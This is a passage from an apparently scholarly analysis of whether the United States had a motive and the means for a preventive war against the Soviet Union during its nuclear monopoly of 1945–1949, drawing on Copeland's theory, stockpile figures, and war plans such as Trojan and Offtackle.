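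Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, found little evidence for any of power transition theory's main empirical claims. They argue that hardly any state has ever dominated the European or the world system long enough to arrange it to suit itself, and that transitions between the leading powers are very rare. With so few cases, much depends on how one counts them. Levy had already warned that which states count as leader and challenger depends on the region one looks at and how one defines power. Germany in 1914 was a rising challenger compared with Britain but a declining power compared with Russia.

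### Copeland on deep and inevitable decline

Copeland's dynamic differentials theory, published in 2000, holds that strong states start major wars when they fear a deep and inevitable decline, meaning that their leaders expect to fall far and believe that nothing short of war could stop it. Even a state that wants only to be safe may attack a rival that has done it no harm, because it cannot be sure how the rival will behave once it is stronger. The rival's reassurances do little to remove this uncertainty, since a rising state that means harm has good reason to hide it.

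To say when decline looks inevitable, Copeland separates military strength from economic strength and from potential power, the population, resources and technology that a state could later turn into wealth and arms. He then describes three forms of decline:

- **Stagnation.** A state's economy and technology fall behind those of other countries, and its armed forces eventually follow. Spain before the Thirty Years' War is an example. Reform might reverse the trend, so leaders will usually try that first.
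- **Inferiority in economic and potential power.** A state has the best army but a smaller base than its rival, which has not yet made full use of its own. Germany's generals saw Russia this way in 1914. Reform at home does little good, because the gap comes from the rival's size.
- **Short-term oscillations.** Neither side's underlying strength changes much, but one side's arms programme or alliances are about to succeed and the other's are not. The loss may be temporary, and a determined response can often make it good.

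Inferiority in potential power is the most dangerous kind because it gives leaders the strongest reason to think their position can only get worse. A state that leads in arms, wealth and potential should worry less about losing some military advantage, since it can hope to win it back.

The strength a state needs to act on such fears depends on the number of great powers. Where there are several, an attacker may face a coalition, and even if it beats its rival it may emerge weaker than the powers that stayed out. Copeland argues that only a state with marked military superiority will take that risk. Where there are only two, no third power is strong enough to exploit the attacker's exhaustion or help restrain the rising state, so a state that is merely equal to its rival, or even somewhat weaker, may go to war. His older examples are Sparta against Athens, Carthage against Rome, and France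 against the Habsburgs. Because the two sides were roughly equal, these wars also look like power transitions, but the theories differ on who began them and why, and Copeland holds that it was the state afraid of falling behind.

Leaders of a declining state usually have options short of major war, such as building more weapons, tightening alliances, cutting off trade or provoking a crisis to force concessions. Harder policies do more to stop the decline, but they also raise the risk of a war that neither side intended. In Copeland's theory, leaders weigh the risk of further decline against the risk of unintended war, and start a major war only if it looks safer than all the alternatives.

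Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose that leaders care only about their country's chance of survival. If they do nothing, they expect a 50% chance of a later war, which the country would have a 30% chance of surviving, so its overall chance is 65%. Attacking now would give it 70%, which is better than doing nothing. But suppose that arming and finding allies would cut the chance of a later war to 20% and raise the chance of surviving it to 50%, while adding a 5% risk of an accidental war now, which the country would have the same 70% chance of surviving. Its overall chance would then be about 89%, and leaders would have no reason to attack. If the same policy cut the chance of a later war only to 45%, left the chance of surviving it at 30%, and carried a 20% risk of accidental war, the overall figure would be just under 69%, and leaders would choose to attack. In that last case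 decline is "inevitable" in the sense that matters to Copeland, because policies short of war hardly work.

According to Fuerst, Copeland applies the same reasoning to the Cold War, attributing the Berlin crises of 1948 and 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis to the fear that the other side's current programmes would succeed, which is the oscillating form of decline. He attributes Germany's decisions in 1914 and 1939 to its long-term fear of Russia.

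Fuerst objects that Copeland predicts too many wars because he neglects what the rising state can do to prevent them, such as accepting limits on its own power. West Germany, for example, joined the European Coal and Steel Community and agreed to restrictions on its rearmament, and France stopped obstructing its recovery. Egypt, by contrast, did not try to reassure Israel before 1956, because President Gamal Abdel Nasser thought an Israeli attack unlikely and feared that conciliation would damage his standing at home and in the Arab world. In Fuerst's model, a rising state that sees little danger of attack will stay passive or even press for more. Stalin's behaviour is therefore evidence of how likely he thought an American attack was.

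Another criticism concerns expected wars that do not happen. Fuerst discusses a related theory by Stephen Van Evera, who argues that declining states are tempted to use a closing "window of opportunity". American restraint toward the Soviet Union in the early 1950s was hard to explain with this theory. Van Evera replied that the window was only of middling size and that American leaders thought a war would be very costly. Fuerst finds this plausible but notes that the theory did not systematically account for the cost of fighting. Copeland's weighing of alternatives does include such costs, but it leaves critics with more judgements to check.

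### What the theories imply for 1945–1949

Applied strictly to the nuclear monopoly, the theories disagree about whether it was a dangerous period at all.

| Theory | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Levy's preventive motivation | A motive to attack that grows as the Soviet bomb gets nearer, weakened by other ways of staying safe | Caution while its position improves |
| Power transition theory | No attack, because it is dominant and satisfied | No major war, because it is dissatisfied but far too weak |
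| Dynamic differentials theory | War if decline looks deep and nothing milder would stop it; otherwise harder policies short of war | No provocation while it is rising; a crisis if it expects to lose ground |

Power transition theory fits the peace most easily. The American economy was much larger than the Soviet one, so the two countries were nowhere near parity, and a great war would have been evidence against the theory. Organski and Kugler did not think the bomb changed this. In *Deterrence and the Arms Race*, Kugler, Organski and Fox (1980) argued that states without nuclear weapons had repeatedly defied states that had them, and their first example was the Berlin blockade of 1948. If the monopoly gave the United States so little influence, losing it was a small loss. But the blockade is an uncertain example, because fear of the bomb may be part of the reason Soviet forces did not attack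 the Western garrisons or shoot down the aircraft that supplied them.

Some of Levy's conditions favored preventive war and others did not. The Soviet Union was about to acquire nuclear weapons, and American leaders expected it to exploit its strength. But few of them expected a deliberate Soviet attack, and they could rely on economic aid and allies instead of war. Levy's approach implies that interest in preventive war should have risen between 1945 and 1949 as the end of the American monopoly approached. It also implies that interest should have been greatest among officials who thought a later war was certain, but it does not firmly predict that the United States would attack.

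Copeland's theory is the one that could have forecast a war, since the postwar world had two great powers and the United States was the stronger. The forecast depends on the kind of decline American leaders feared. If they saw the Soviet bomb as an oscillation that more American bombs and stronger allies could offset, Copeland would expect a harder policy with some risk of a crisis, which is how he interprets Truman's early containment. If they saw it as the first sign that a country with more people and land would overtake the United States in everything, he would expect preventive war to be much more likely.

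The theories also disagree about how the Soviet Union should have behaved. A rising state that expects its own atomic bomb within a few years has much to gain by waiting (a large Δ in the calculation above), so it should avoid confrontation. Yet Stalin blockaded Berlin fourteen months before his first test. Power transition theory does not rule this out, because a blockade is not a major war, but it gives no reason for such a weak challenger to take the risk. Copeland's theory does, because by 1948 the Marshall Plan and the Western plans for a German state threatened to shift power in Europe against the Soviet Union, so Stalin also had a decline to fear. The United States was losing its lead in weapons while the Soviet Union was losing ground in Germany. Levy thought this kind of mutual fear possible, but a theory with one rising and one declining state leaves it out.

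## Was the United States a declining power?

After 1945 the United States lost ground to the Soviet Union on most of the usual measures of strength. Much of the loss came because the Americans sent their soldiers home and the Soviets repaired the damage from the Second World War. But the American lead in atomic weapons grew every year of the monopoly and for long afterwards.

### Output, steel and population

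*The Soviet Union versus the United States* compares the two economies using estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. By his estimates, American output was almost five times the Soviet level in 1945 and less than three times by 1949. The table gives his figures for output and population, along with each country's steel production. The American number comes first in each cell.

| Measure | 1946 | 1949 | 1955 |
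|---|---|---|---|
| Output (billions of 1990 dollars) | 1,305 / 333 | 1,340 / 466 | 1,808 / 648 |
| Output per head (1990 dollars) | 9,200 / 1,900 | 8,900 / 2,600 | 10,900 / 3,300 |
| Steel (millions of tonnes) | 60 / 13 | 71 / 23 | 106 / 45 |
| Population (millions) | 142 / 174 | 150 / 178 | 166 / 196 |

Nearly half of the fall in the American lead happened between 1945 and 1946, when the Soviet economy did not grow. American output dropped by a fifth that year because the government stopped buying arms. Over the next three years Soviet output rose by 40%, while American output rose by less than 3%.

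Soviet growth in 1946–49 was mostly recovery from the war. Germany had occupied and wrecked much of the country's industrial west, and output did not regain its 1940 level until 1948. An economy can grow very fast while it repairs railways and reopens mines, but not for long afterwards. If the 1946–49 trend had continued, the Soviet economy would have caught up with the American one around 1959. But the American economy was still 2.8 times as large in 1955, almost the same ratio as in 1949, and about 2.4 times as large in 1960.

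Soviet steel production kept gaining on American production for longer. The American lead fell from 4.5 to 1 in 1946 to 3 to 1 in 1949 and about 2.3 to 1 in 1955. The 1949 ratio understates the American lead because a recession and a strike cut American production that year. The absolute gap was 47 million tonnes in both 1946 and 1949, and widened to about 61 million by 1955.

The United States was gaining on the Soviet Union in population. In 1940 the Soviet Union had almost one and a half times as many people as the United States, but the war killed about 27 million Soviet citizens, and by 1949 the ratio was less than 1.2. Population is part of potential power, which matters most in Copeland's account of decline, and the war had set the Soviet population back by a generation.

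American officials still expected Soviet power to grow a great deal. Admiral William Leahy, the president's military chief of staff, wrote in 1944 of the "recent phenomenal development" of Russian strength, which he thought would continue. In April 1945 the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency, concluded that the Soviet Union could within a few years be much more powerful than Germany or Japan had ever been. Both judgements could be right even if the Soviet Union remained far weaker than the United States.

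The Correlates of War project, which compiles data on states and their wars, scores a country's strength by averaging its shares of the world's population, city population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. The American score fell from about 38% in 1945 to a little under 30% in 1949, while the Soviet score rose from roughly 12% to roughly 17%. But 1945 is a misleading starting point for judging American decline, because American war spending was then near its peak and Germany and Japan lay in ruins. The score also leaves out atomic weapons.

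### Soldiers

The military shift was sharper, almost entirely because the two sides demobilised at different speeds. In the spring of 1945 each country had more than eleven million people under arms. By 1948 the United States had about 1.4 million and the Soviet Union about 2.9 million. The Americans spent slightly more on each soldier, but that advantage had shrunk considerably by 1947. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* describes this as surprising, because the United States put more of its money into ships and aircraft, which cost more than infantry.

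In Europe the imbalance was much larger. British planners estimated in March 1949 that the Western powers could gather about ten divisions and some brigades to meet a Soviet attack. The Soviet Union had 30 to 35 divisions in Eastern Europe and another 135 to 140 at home. In 1948 American intelligence rated a Soviet mechanised division at two-thirds of the fighting power of an American armoured division, and a Soviet rifle division at half that of an American infantry division. By these ratings, the Soviet divisions already in Eastern Europe were still equivalent to between 15 and 23 American ones.

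The United States could have reversed this loss, since it had the money and the people for a much larger army. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* (April 1950), a strategy review that Truman ordered after the Soviet test, estimated that the Soviet Union was putting nearly 40% of its resources into arms and investment and could not go much above 50%. It estimated that the United States was putting in about 20% and could go above 50%. After the Korean War began that June, American forces more than doubled in two years, to about 3.6 million.

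A Soviet conquest of Western Europe would have been much harder to reverse. In November 1948 Truman approved NSC 20/4, a policy paper warning that Soviet control of Europe and parts of the Middle East would lead to "an eventual concentration of hostile power" that threatened American security. Marshall considered Soviet domination of all of Germany the greatest danger. Officials who thought this way feared a decline that depended on who controlled the Ruhr's coal and steel and could have happened with or without a Soviet bomb.

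### Counting American bombs

There are two published series of figures for the American stockpile. The official series, from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1994), is 2, 9, 13, 50 and 170 for 1945 to 1949. The other is 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235 for the same years, and appears in sources including Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, in the reference work *Historical Statistics of the United States*. A reader who sees both might conclude that historians disagree about the size of the arsenal by a factor of two or more.

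Each of the higher figures is the average of the official count for that year and the next, rounded up where necessary. The figure for 1948 is the average of 50 and 170, which is 110, and the figure for 1949 is the average of 170 and 299, which is 234.5, rounded up to 235. The pattern holds for every year from 1945 to 1960, probably because the official counts are for 30 June, when the American government's financial year then ended, and someone wanted figures for 31 December. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) lists the same explosive yields as the Department of Energy by financial year. It also cites a historian's count of at least 292 nuclear cores on 30 June 1950, very close to the official 299.

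The averaging gives a wrong result for 1945. No finished atomic bomb existed on 30 June of that year, so the official figure of 2 must refer to a later date, and the 6 in the other series is probably too high.

The Soviet column in the next table comes from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a list that the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP published. The American column is the year-end series. Johnston's *Nuclear Stockpiles*, a compilation of competing estimates, traces a list with almost the same title to a regular column in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Soviet numbers are much less certain than the American ones because the Soviet government published almost nothing about its forces.

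| Year | US bombs, mid-year | US total yield (megatons) | US bombs, year-end | Soviet bombs, year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 640 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 | 1,005 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 | 1,436 | 120 |
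| 1954 | 1,703 | 339 | 2,063 | 150 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 3,057 | 200 |

For the first two years of its monopoly, the United States had very few nuclear weapons. It added only four bombs in the year to mid-1947, then built 43 in the next year and 123 in the year after that. It probably had about 190 when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

The number of aircraft able to carry atomic bombs also grew. According to Norris and Cochran, the Air Force had 23 suitably modified bombers at the end of 1946, 60 on 1 December 1948, 121 by the middle of January 1949, 225 at the start of 1950 and 264 that July. So American atomic power was at its greatest, and rising fastest, in the last months of the monopoly, and any decline in this respect still lay ahead.

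### From one Soviet test to an arsenal

The device that exploded at Semipalatinsk used all the plutonium the Soviet Union then had for a bomb. According to Holloway, there was enough for a second bomb on 1 November 1949 and a third on 28 December. At that pace the Soviet Union could have made about six bombs a year, which fits the estimate of 5 at the end of 1950. The second Soviet test came in September 1951, more than two years after the first. At the end of 1951 the Soviet Union could deliver only a handful of weapons, well below the 25 in the table.

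The Soviet Union also had no good way to deliver a bomb to the United States. Its main long-range bomber, the Tu-4, was a copy of the American B-29 and could reach most American targets only on a one-way flight. Norris and Cochran begin their list of Soviet intercontinental bombers in 1956, with 40 aircraft. American bombers could use bases in Britain, and from 1948 the Air Force also received the B-36, which could reach the Soviet Union from American soil without refueling in the air.

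At the end of 1950 the United States had about 74 bombs for every Soviet one. The ratio fell to 12 to 1 in 1953 and then rose to 15 to 1 in 1955, but the American lead in number of bombs grew every year, from about 360 in 1950 to more than 2,800 in 1955. The total yield of the American arsenal was almost 700 times as large in 1955 as in 1949, because it now included hydrogen bombs, which use a fission explosion to set off a much larger one. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb in August 1953 and a full one in November 1955.

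The American nuclear lead peaked after the early 1950s. In 1964 the United States still had about six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013), and the Soviet stockpile did not become larger than the American one until the late 1970s.

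Counting warheads understates the shift, though. The three-hundredth American bomb added less to American strength than the first ten Soviet bombs took away, because before 1949 no enemy could have destroyed an American city with a single aircraft. Even a lead of 15 to 1 would not have protected a city if one Soviet bomb got through. The United States was therefore becoming both stronger as an attacker and more exposed as a target. The usual models combine these changes into a single chance of winning and a cost of war.

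### When officials thought it would happen

In September 1944, ten months before the Trinity test, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the two scientists in charge of American war research, told the Secretary of War that the American lead would be short. They thought any country with good scientific and technical resources could reach the position the United States had then reached in three or four years. In May 1945, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the committee advising Truman on atomic policy that twenty years was a better estimate.

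Groves had a low opinion of Soviet industry and believed that the United States and Britain controlled nearly all the good uranium ore. But the Soviet Union obtained ore from eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia, and spies passed it the American bomb design from Los Alamos, which undermined both parts of his reasoning. Bush and Conant predicted the timing of the Soviet bomb much more accurately. The Soviet Union tested its bomb four years and nine days after Stalin signed the decree that began the crash programme.

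Intelligence officers settled on dates in between. In October 1946 the CIA's immediate predecessor thought the Soviet Union would probably have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 the CIA had put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953, and it was still giving those dates in the summer of 1949. Within five years, people with access to the same secrets had offered forecasts ranging from about 1948 to 1965. A president who believed Groves had no reason to hurry, while one who believed Bush and Conant might have had only two or three years to act once the Soviet Union became a clear rival.

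The premise that the Soviet Union was certain to get the bomb matches expert opinion at the time. Truman was a partial exception. He signed a declaration in 1945 that no nation could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons, but in January 1953, a few days after leaving office, he told a reporter he was not convinced the Russians had a working bomb.

A state that would attack a rising rival if it knew when the balance of power would shift may not attack if the date is uncertain. Take the earlier example, in which the rising state's chance of winning jumps from 0.3 to 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9 and the declining state makes the offers, and suppose that war would destroy 10% of the stake. If both states know that the jump will come in four periods, the declining state takes most of the stake until just before the jump and then attacks. Now suppose that neither knows the date and that the jump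 has a one in four chance of arriving in each period, so that the average wait is still four periods. The declining state then faces the same choice in every period until the jump, with no known last chance to attack. It attacks only if war would destroy less than about 4.4% of the stake, so in this case it does not attack.

American officials were somewhere between these two cases. They did not know exactly when the Soviet Union would get the bomb, but they thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date. Anyone who trusted that estimate could see no danger in waiting through 1949. The forecast therefore removed the pressure that officials would have felt if they had thought the bomb could come in any year. The Soviet Union tested its bomb before the supposedly safe period ended.

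After the Soviet test, officials overestimated the Soviet stockpile. The CIA estimates in *NSC 68* put it at 10 to 20 bombs by mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954. The later figures in the table are 5 for the end of 1950 and 150 for the end of 1954. *NSC 68* warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to make a surprise atomic attack on the United States, and treated 1954 as a year of particular danger.

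### How the balance looked to officials, 1949–1954

In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), whose title refers to the American nuclear advantage, the historian Marc Trachtenberg studied how these changes affected American policy. He found that officials thought constantly about the trend in the balance, and that the trend they saw changed direction more than once.

In 1950 and 1951 American officials believed that the United States was dangerously weak. It had hundreds of bombs by then, but the Soviet Union had broken the monopoly, Western Europe was still almost undefended, and the new American forces would take two or three years to build. Officials thought the country was not ready for a general war. Trachtenberg connects this belief with American caution in Korea, where the government was anxious not to widen the war before rearmament had taken effect.

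By late 1952 the defence budget had roughly tripled since 1950 and the stockpile had passed a thousand bombs, which made officials more willing to risk a confrontation. They expected this advantage to be temporary, because once the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs and the aircraft to deliver them, it would be able to devastate the United States however many weapons the Americans had. The argument for forcing a confrontation was therefore more persuasive in 1953 and 1954 than in the monopoly years, which counts against the view that the United States lost its chance for a preventive war in August 1949.

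Judging by the stockpile table alone, the best American opportunity came in the early 1950s, but that makes it hard to explain why American leaders felt so exposed at the start of that period. Their fears came from the weakness of their ground forces and the time it would take to use their economic advantage. They worried about a gap of a few years and thought money could close it, which is much closer to Copeland's short-term oscillation than to deep and inevitable decline.

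Whether the United States was declining therefore depends on the measure and the dates. Between 1945 and 1949 its lead in output and steel shrank, quickly at first, and it gave up its parity in soldiers, but it gained in population and in bombs. Between 1949 and 1955 its lead in output barely changed, its army grew and its lead in bombs became enormous. The one loss that no American programme could reverse was the safety of American cities from atomic attack. That loss began with the first Soviet atomic test, in Kazakhstan, and took most of the following decade to become serious.

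## What a preventive war would have cost and achieved

Until August 1949 the Soviet Union could not have responded to an American atomic attack with atomic weapons of its own, but its army could have overrun most of Western Europe. Anyone who considered attacking first had to weigh the damage the bombs would do against the territory the Red Army would seize. American planners estimated how many cities they could bomb, how many people would die, how far the Soviet army would advance and how long it would take to drive it back, but they did not put a percentage on the chance of victory. A modeller has to infer that chance, and the overall losses, from their estimates.

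American planners assumed that the Soviet Union had started the war. An American first strike would have gone better in the opening days, because the United States could have moved its bombers and bombs into position beforehand. But the Soviet army would have been just as large, so the plans are a fair guide to a preventive war, though perhaps slightly pessimistic.

### Operation Unthinkable

British planners studied such a war before anyone had an atomic bomb. In the spring of 1945 Winston Churchill asked what it would take to impose Western terms on Stalin, especially over Poland. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* quotes his fear that the Western armies would soon melt away while Russia kept two or three hundred divisions. The planners reported on 22 May, two weeks after Germany surrendered, under the code name Operation Unthinkable. They imagined about 47 British and American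 divisions attacking on 1 July against Soviet forces equivalent to about 170 Allied divisions, and considered rearming German troops to narrow the gap.

British military planners thought a quick victory in eastern Germany and Poland might persuade Stalin to give way. If he refused, the Allies would be in a total war with no obvious place to stop, against an enemy who had survived a German advance to the Volga. The planners believed only the complete defeat of the Soviet Union would bring a lasting result. On 8 June 1945 the Chiefs of Staff told Churchill that a quick, limited success was beyond their power and that the war would be long, with the odds heavily against them. Churchill gave up the idea of attacking and asked how Britain could defend itself if the Americans went home.

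### From Pincher to Offtackle

The first American plans still look much like the war against Germany, even though the Americans had the atomic bomb, which the British planners had not counted on. Pincher went through four drafts between April and June 1946. In Gentile's account, bombers would fly from Britain, Egypt and India and the Navy would guard the sea lanes while the United States mobilised an army to invade the Soviet Union. That October, according to Battle's *Atomic Cowboys* (2026), air planners proposed to begin by attacking seventeen cities that accounted for two-thirds of Soviet oil production. One Air Force general admitted that there would not be enough aircraft for all the bases on the planners' charts.

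Broiler, the war plan of late 1947, called for dropping 34 atomic bombs on 24 cities, including seven on Moscow. The planners did not know how many bombs the United States had and assumed at least 100, but it had 13 in the middle of that year. Some targets were so far from the available bases that B-29 crews would not have enough fuel to return, which Air Force leaders quietly accepted.

Historians differ over what the planners expected the bombing to achieve. Njolstad (1994), in *In Search of Superiority*, interprets Pincher and Broiler as attempts to paralyse the Soviet will to fight and bring an early surrender. Gentile thinks the planners mainly wanted to destroy Soviet industry and regarded civilian suffering as an extra benefit. The difference matters for the war's likely toll, because a country whose will breaks may surrender within weeks, while one that loses its factories can fight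 on with the weapons it already has. The planners of Crankshaft (1948) considered attacking the population directly but decided against it because they did not understand how killing people would break a nation's will.

Halfmoon, which followed in the spring of 1948, called for a fighting retreat to the Rhine. Planners expected the first seventy bombs to destroy 72% of Soviet oil production, but the arsenal held only fifty that June. The United States did not have as many bombs as its plans required until 1949. Trojan, the plan in force early that year, allowed for 147 bombs on 70 cities, by Battle's count. Offtackle, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved in December, allowed for 220 bombs on 104 cities.

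The planners expected the Soviet army to move faster than the bombing could affect it. The table compares the timetable for the atomic attack under Trojan with an Allied intelligence estimate of how far Soviet troops could get. Both come from *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), a report to the Joint Chiefs.

| Days after the war begins | Soviet army | American atomic offensive |
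|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | Reaches the Rhine | |
| 14 | | Completes attacks on 30 cities |
| 15–20 | Reaches the Meuse and the Somme | |
| 25 | Reaches the Seine | |
| 30 | | Completes attacks on the other 40; most of the bombs are gone |
| 50–60 | Reaches the Pyrenees and the Atlantic | |
| 75 | Holds Italy and Scandinavia | |

The intelligence officers left atomic bombing out of their estimate because nobody had told them when or on what scale it would happen. They also assumed that large armies could advance across a whole continent on a tight schedule, which armies seldom do. The Western powers would have had too few troops to stop the advance even if it had taken twice as long.

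According to Condit's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (1996), the Offtackle planners judged that they could not hold even a foothold north of the Pyrenees. They expected to land again in Western Europe from Britain and North Africa about 24 months after the war began, with some 41 divisions and 63 groups of tactical aircraft. Holloway compares the expected situation to that of 1942–43, with campaigns like those of 1944–45 still to come.

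The United States would have had trouble raising the forces. Under Cogwheel, a 1948 mobilisation plan, the Army would have grown from 20 divisions to 80 in two years. The Munitions Board, which checked such plans against the country's resources, found that this one would be short 270,000 people after the first year and 4.2 million after the second. Aircraft, tanks and copper would also have run short.

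The largest cost of a preventive war would probably have been the Soviet seizure of the Ruhr at its start, which would have given Stalin the control of Germany that Marshall feared most. The United States would then have had to fight its way back through the countries it was paying to rebuild.

### The Harmon committee's answer

James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, did not believe that air power could win a war by itself. In October 1948 he asked the Joint Chiefs whether the bombers could reach their targets and what the bombing would do to the Soviet war effort and will to fight. The Chiefs gave the second question to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. They reported on 12 May 1949.

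The committee examined the first thirty days of Trojan. It assumed that every bomb would reach its target area and that half would fall within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. On those assumptions the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million, out of 28 million in the seventy cities. Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30 to 40 percent, though not permanently. The damage would be very uneven:

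- oil refining, 60 to 75%
- high-grade aviation fuel, 70 to 95%
- steel, 35 to 50%
- electric power, almost nothing

The committee lacked good information on most Soviet factories, so for industry as a whole it calculated the share of the country's urban area that the blasts would cover and assumed that factories were spread in much the same way. The overall figure is therefore rough.

It was more certain that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union capitulate or seriously weaken its leaders' hold on the population. Most Soviet citizens would take the attack as proof of the propaganda about foreign enemies and would fight harder. The attack would also do little to slow the Soviet army's first advances, since the troops would be using stockpiled supplies. They would run into trouble later, as fuel ran out and lost aircraft could not be replaced.

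Recent history supported the committee's judgement. The war with Germany had killed about 27 million Soviet citizens, ten times as many as the committee predicted, and the Soviet government had survived. German industry had maintained production under Allied bombing until 1944, and had increased it in some essential lines. Japan did offer to surrender within days of the second atomic bomb, but by then it had lost its navy and most of its merchant fleet, and the Soviet Union had just attacked it too.

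The committee found that the bombing could not replace the rest of the war, but it called the bomb the only means of doing rapid and serious damage to the Soviet war economy and wanted the United States to be ready to deliver as many bombs as possible. As Condit recounts, the Joint Chiefs broadly agreed when they passed the report on in July, but they would not treat the psychological forecast as more than informed opinion. The committee had based it on books, a Princeton seminar and interviews with people who had served in Moscow. That is thin evidence for how a population would react to something it had never experienced, and the Chiefs were right to be cautious about it.

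### Could the bombers have done it?

The report's most generous assumption was that all the bombs would reach their targets. The committee also calculated that if only half did, deaths would fall to about 1.5 million, and the share of industry in areas with at least light damage would fall from 26% to 13%.

Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that would have carried out the attack, was in poor condition for most of the monopoly. Until the middle of 1948 it had only 30 to 35 bombers that could carry an atomic bomb, all in one group at Roswell, New Mexico. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission held the bombs, and crews would have had to fly the parts to bases abroad and assemble them there. A team of 39 people needed about two days to assemble one bomb, and all the teams together could finish two a day. At that rate, assembling the fifty bombs that existed in June 1948 would have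 taken 25 days. According to the intelligence estimate, Soviet troops would have been at the Seine by then.

The bases were also inadequate. Only one runway in the Cairo–Suez area was longer than 7,000 feet, and many runways in Britain were too short for a loaded B-29. The transport aircraft that would have carried the bombs were busy supplying Berlin for much of 1948 and early 1949. Fewer than half of the command's aircraft were ready for combat during 1949, and spare parts were so scarce that mechanics took stored B-29s apart to keep the active ones flying.

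General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in October 1948 and ordered a practice attack. No crew hit its target. The typical error over 303 bombing runs was 10,100 feet, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy the target. The crews' folders on Soviet cities held old and often inaccurate information, much of it from interviews with former German and Japanese soldiers. Only thirty of the seventy cities in the Trojan war plan had target material good enough for an attack. Aircraft would have had to photograph the other forty after the war began.

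The Air Force and the Navy disagreed about Soviet air defences. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, assured his colleagues in December 1948 that Soviet anti-aircraft guns were ineffective above 25,000 feet and that the Soviet Union had hardly any all-weather fighters. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the chief of naval operations, replied that Vandenberg's conclusions went beyond the known facts. The two services were also competing for money, as the Navy wanted a large new aircraft carrier and the Air Force wanted more bombers. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which had less at stake, largely supported Denfeld in March 1949. It thought Vandenberg's picture was generally accurate, but said the information was so scanty that Soviet defences could well be stronger than they looked.

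In early 1950 the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a research body the Pentagon had set up to settle such disputes, examined Offtackle. According to Battle, it found that Strategic Air Command could support only a third of the planned flights, and even then only if it had first claim on transport aircraft. It also found that the command would lose half its bombers in daylight raids and a third at night. A bomber might drop its bomb before the enemy shot it down, so the share of bombs lost could be smaller than the share of bombers. But after such losses the command would have struggled to mount the second and third rounds of attack that the planners expected to need.

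### Striking only the Soviet atomic programme

A state trying to stop a rival from getting the bomb might prefer to attack only the rival's atomic programme. A handful of bombs might have been enough to destroy the Soviet programme, and this would have spared most of the people in the seventy cities. Trojan's planners had reserved some bombs for Soviet atomic installations, but Harmon and colleagues found that American intelligence did not know enough about where the installations were to justify assigning any bombs to them. They also had no evidence that the attacks on the cities would destroy much of the programme by accident.

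The reactor that produced the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb started up in June 1948 at Chelyabinsk-40, a secret site in the Urals. The CIA's analysts did not know what was going on there, and that summer they mistakenly thought the bomb was probably five years away.

Even with better maps, a limited strike would have risked most of the losses of a general war for a delay of uncertain length. Bombing the reactor would have killed at most some of the scientists and would not have destroyed the design, which Soviet spies had already obtained. The government could also have rebuilt underground. If Stalin had responded to an attack on a few factories by sending his army to the Rhine, the United States would have been in the war that Trojan described, but with fewer bombs and no damage to Soviet oil.

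### What victory would have meant

The Harmon committee quoted the American war aims that the National Security Council had set out in 1948. The Soviet Union was to lose its control over other countries. Any government left on Russian territory must not have enough military power to wage aggressive war, and if a Communist government survived in part of the country, it must not keep enough industry to fight on equal terms. The Council was therefore prepared to accept less than the destruction of the Soviet state, but it did not say how anyone would enforce these limits after the war.

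Occupation would have been the surest way to stop the Soviet bomb program. The Americans could have searched the laboratories and guarded the uranium, as they did in Germany and Japan. But the 41 divisions in the Offtackle war plan were for landing in Western Europe. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with about three million men and failed to defeat it, and an occupying army would have had to go much farther and then stay.

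Replacing the Soviet government with a friendlier one might have taken less effort, but the committee thought bombing alone was unlikely to bring this about. A new government would also have inherited the physicists and the ore, and it would have known that the country had just suffered an atomic attack because it had no bombs of its own. It might have promised not to build any, but that promise would have been hard to trust for the same reason that a rising state's promises are.

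The remaining option was to bomb again whenever the Soviet nuclear programme revived. This would have required bases near the Soviet Union, far better intelligence, and a willingness to kill large numbers of people every few years. Each attack would also have taught the Soviet government to hide its work better.

In Fearon's and Powell's models none of this comes up, because the winner of a war keeps the whole stake forever. In the earlier example, the discount factor is 0.9, the declining state has a 70% chance of winning now, a war destroys 30% of the stake, and the rising state will make the offers later. Attacking was worth 4.9 to the declining state and peace 4.15, so it attacked. If victory keeps the rival down for only four periods, after which the rival again has an even chance in a war and sets the terms, attacking is worth only about 2.8. Victory would have to last at least fourteen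 periods for attacking to be worth more than peace.

No one knows how long an American victory would have lasted. The Soviet Union had built its first bomb in only about four years, despite the devastation of the war. The Harmon committee expected it to have great difficulty restoring production after an atomic attack, so a second attempt might have taken longer. But nothing in the American plans short of occupation would have ended the threat permanently.

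### The case that the odds were improving

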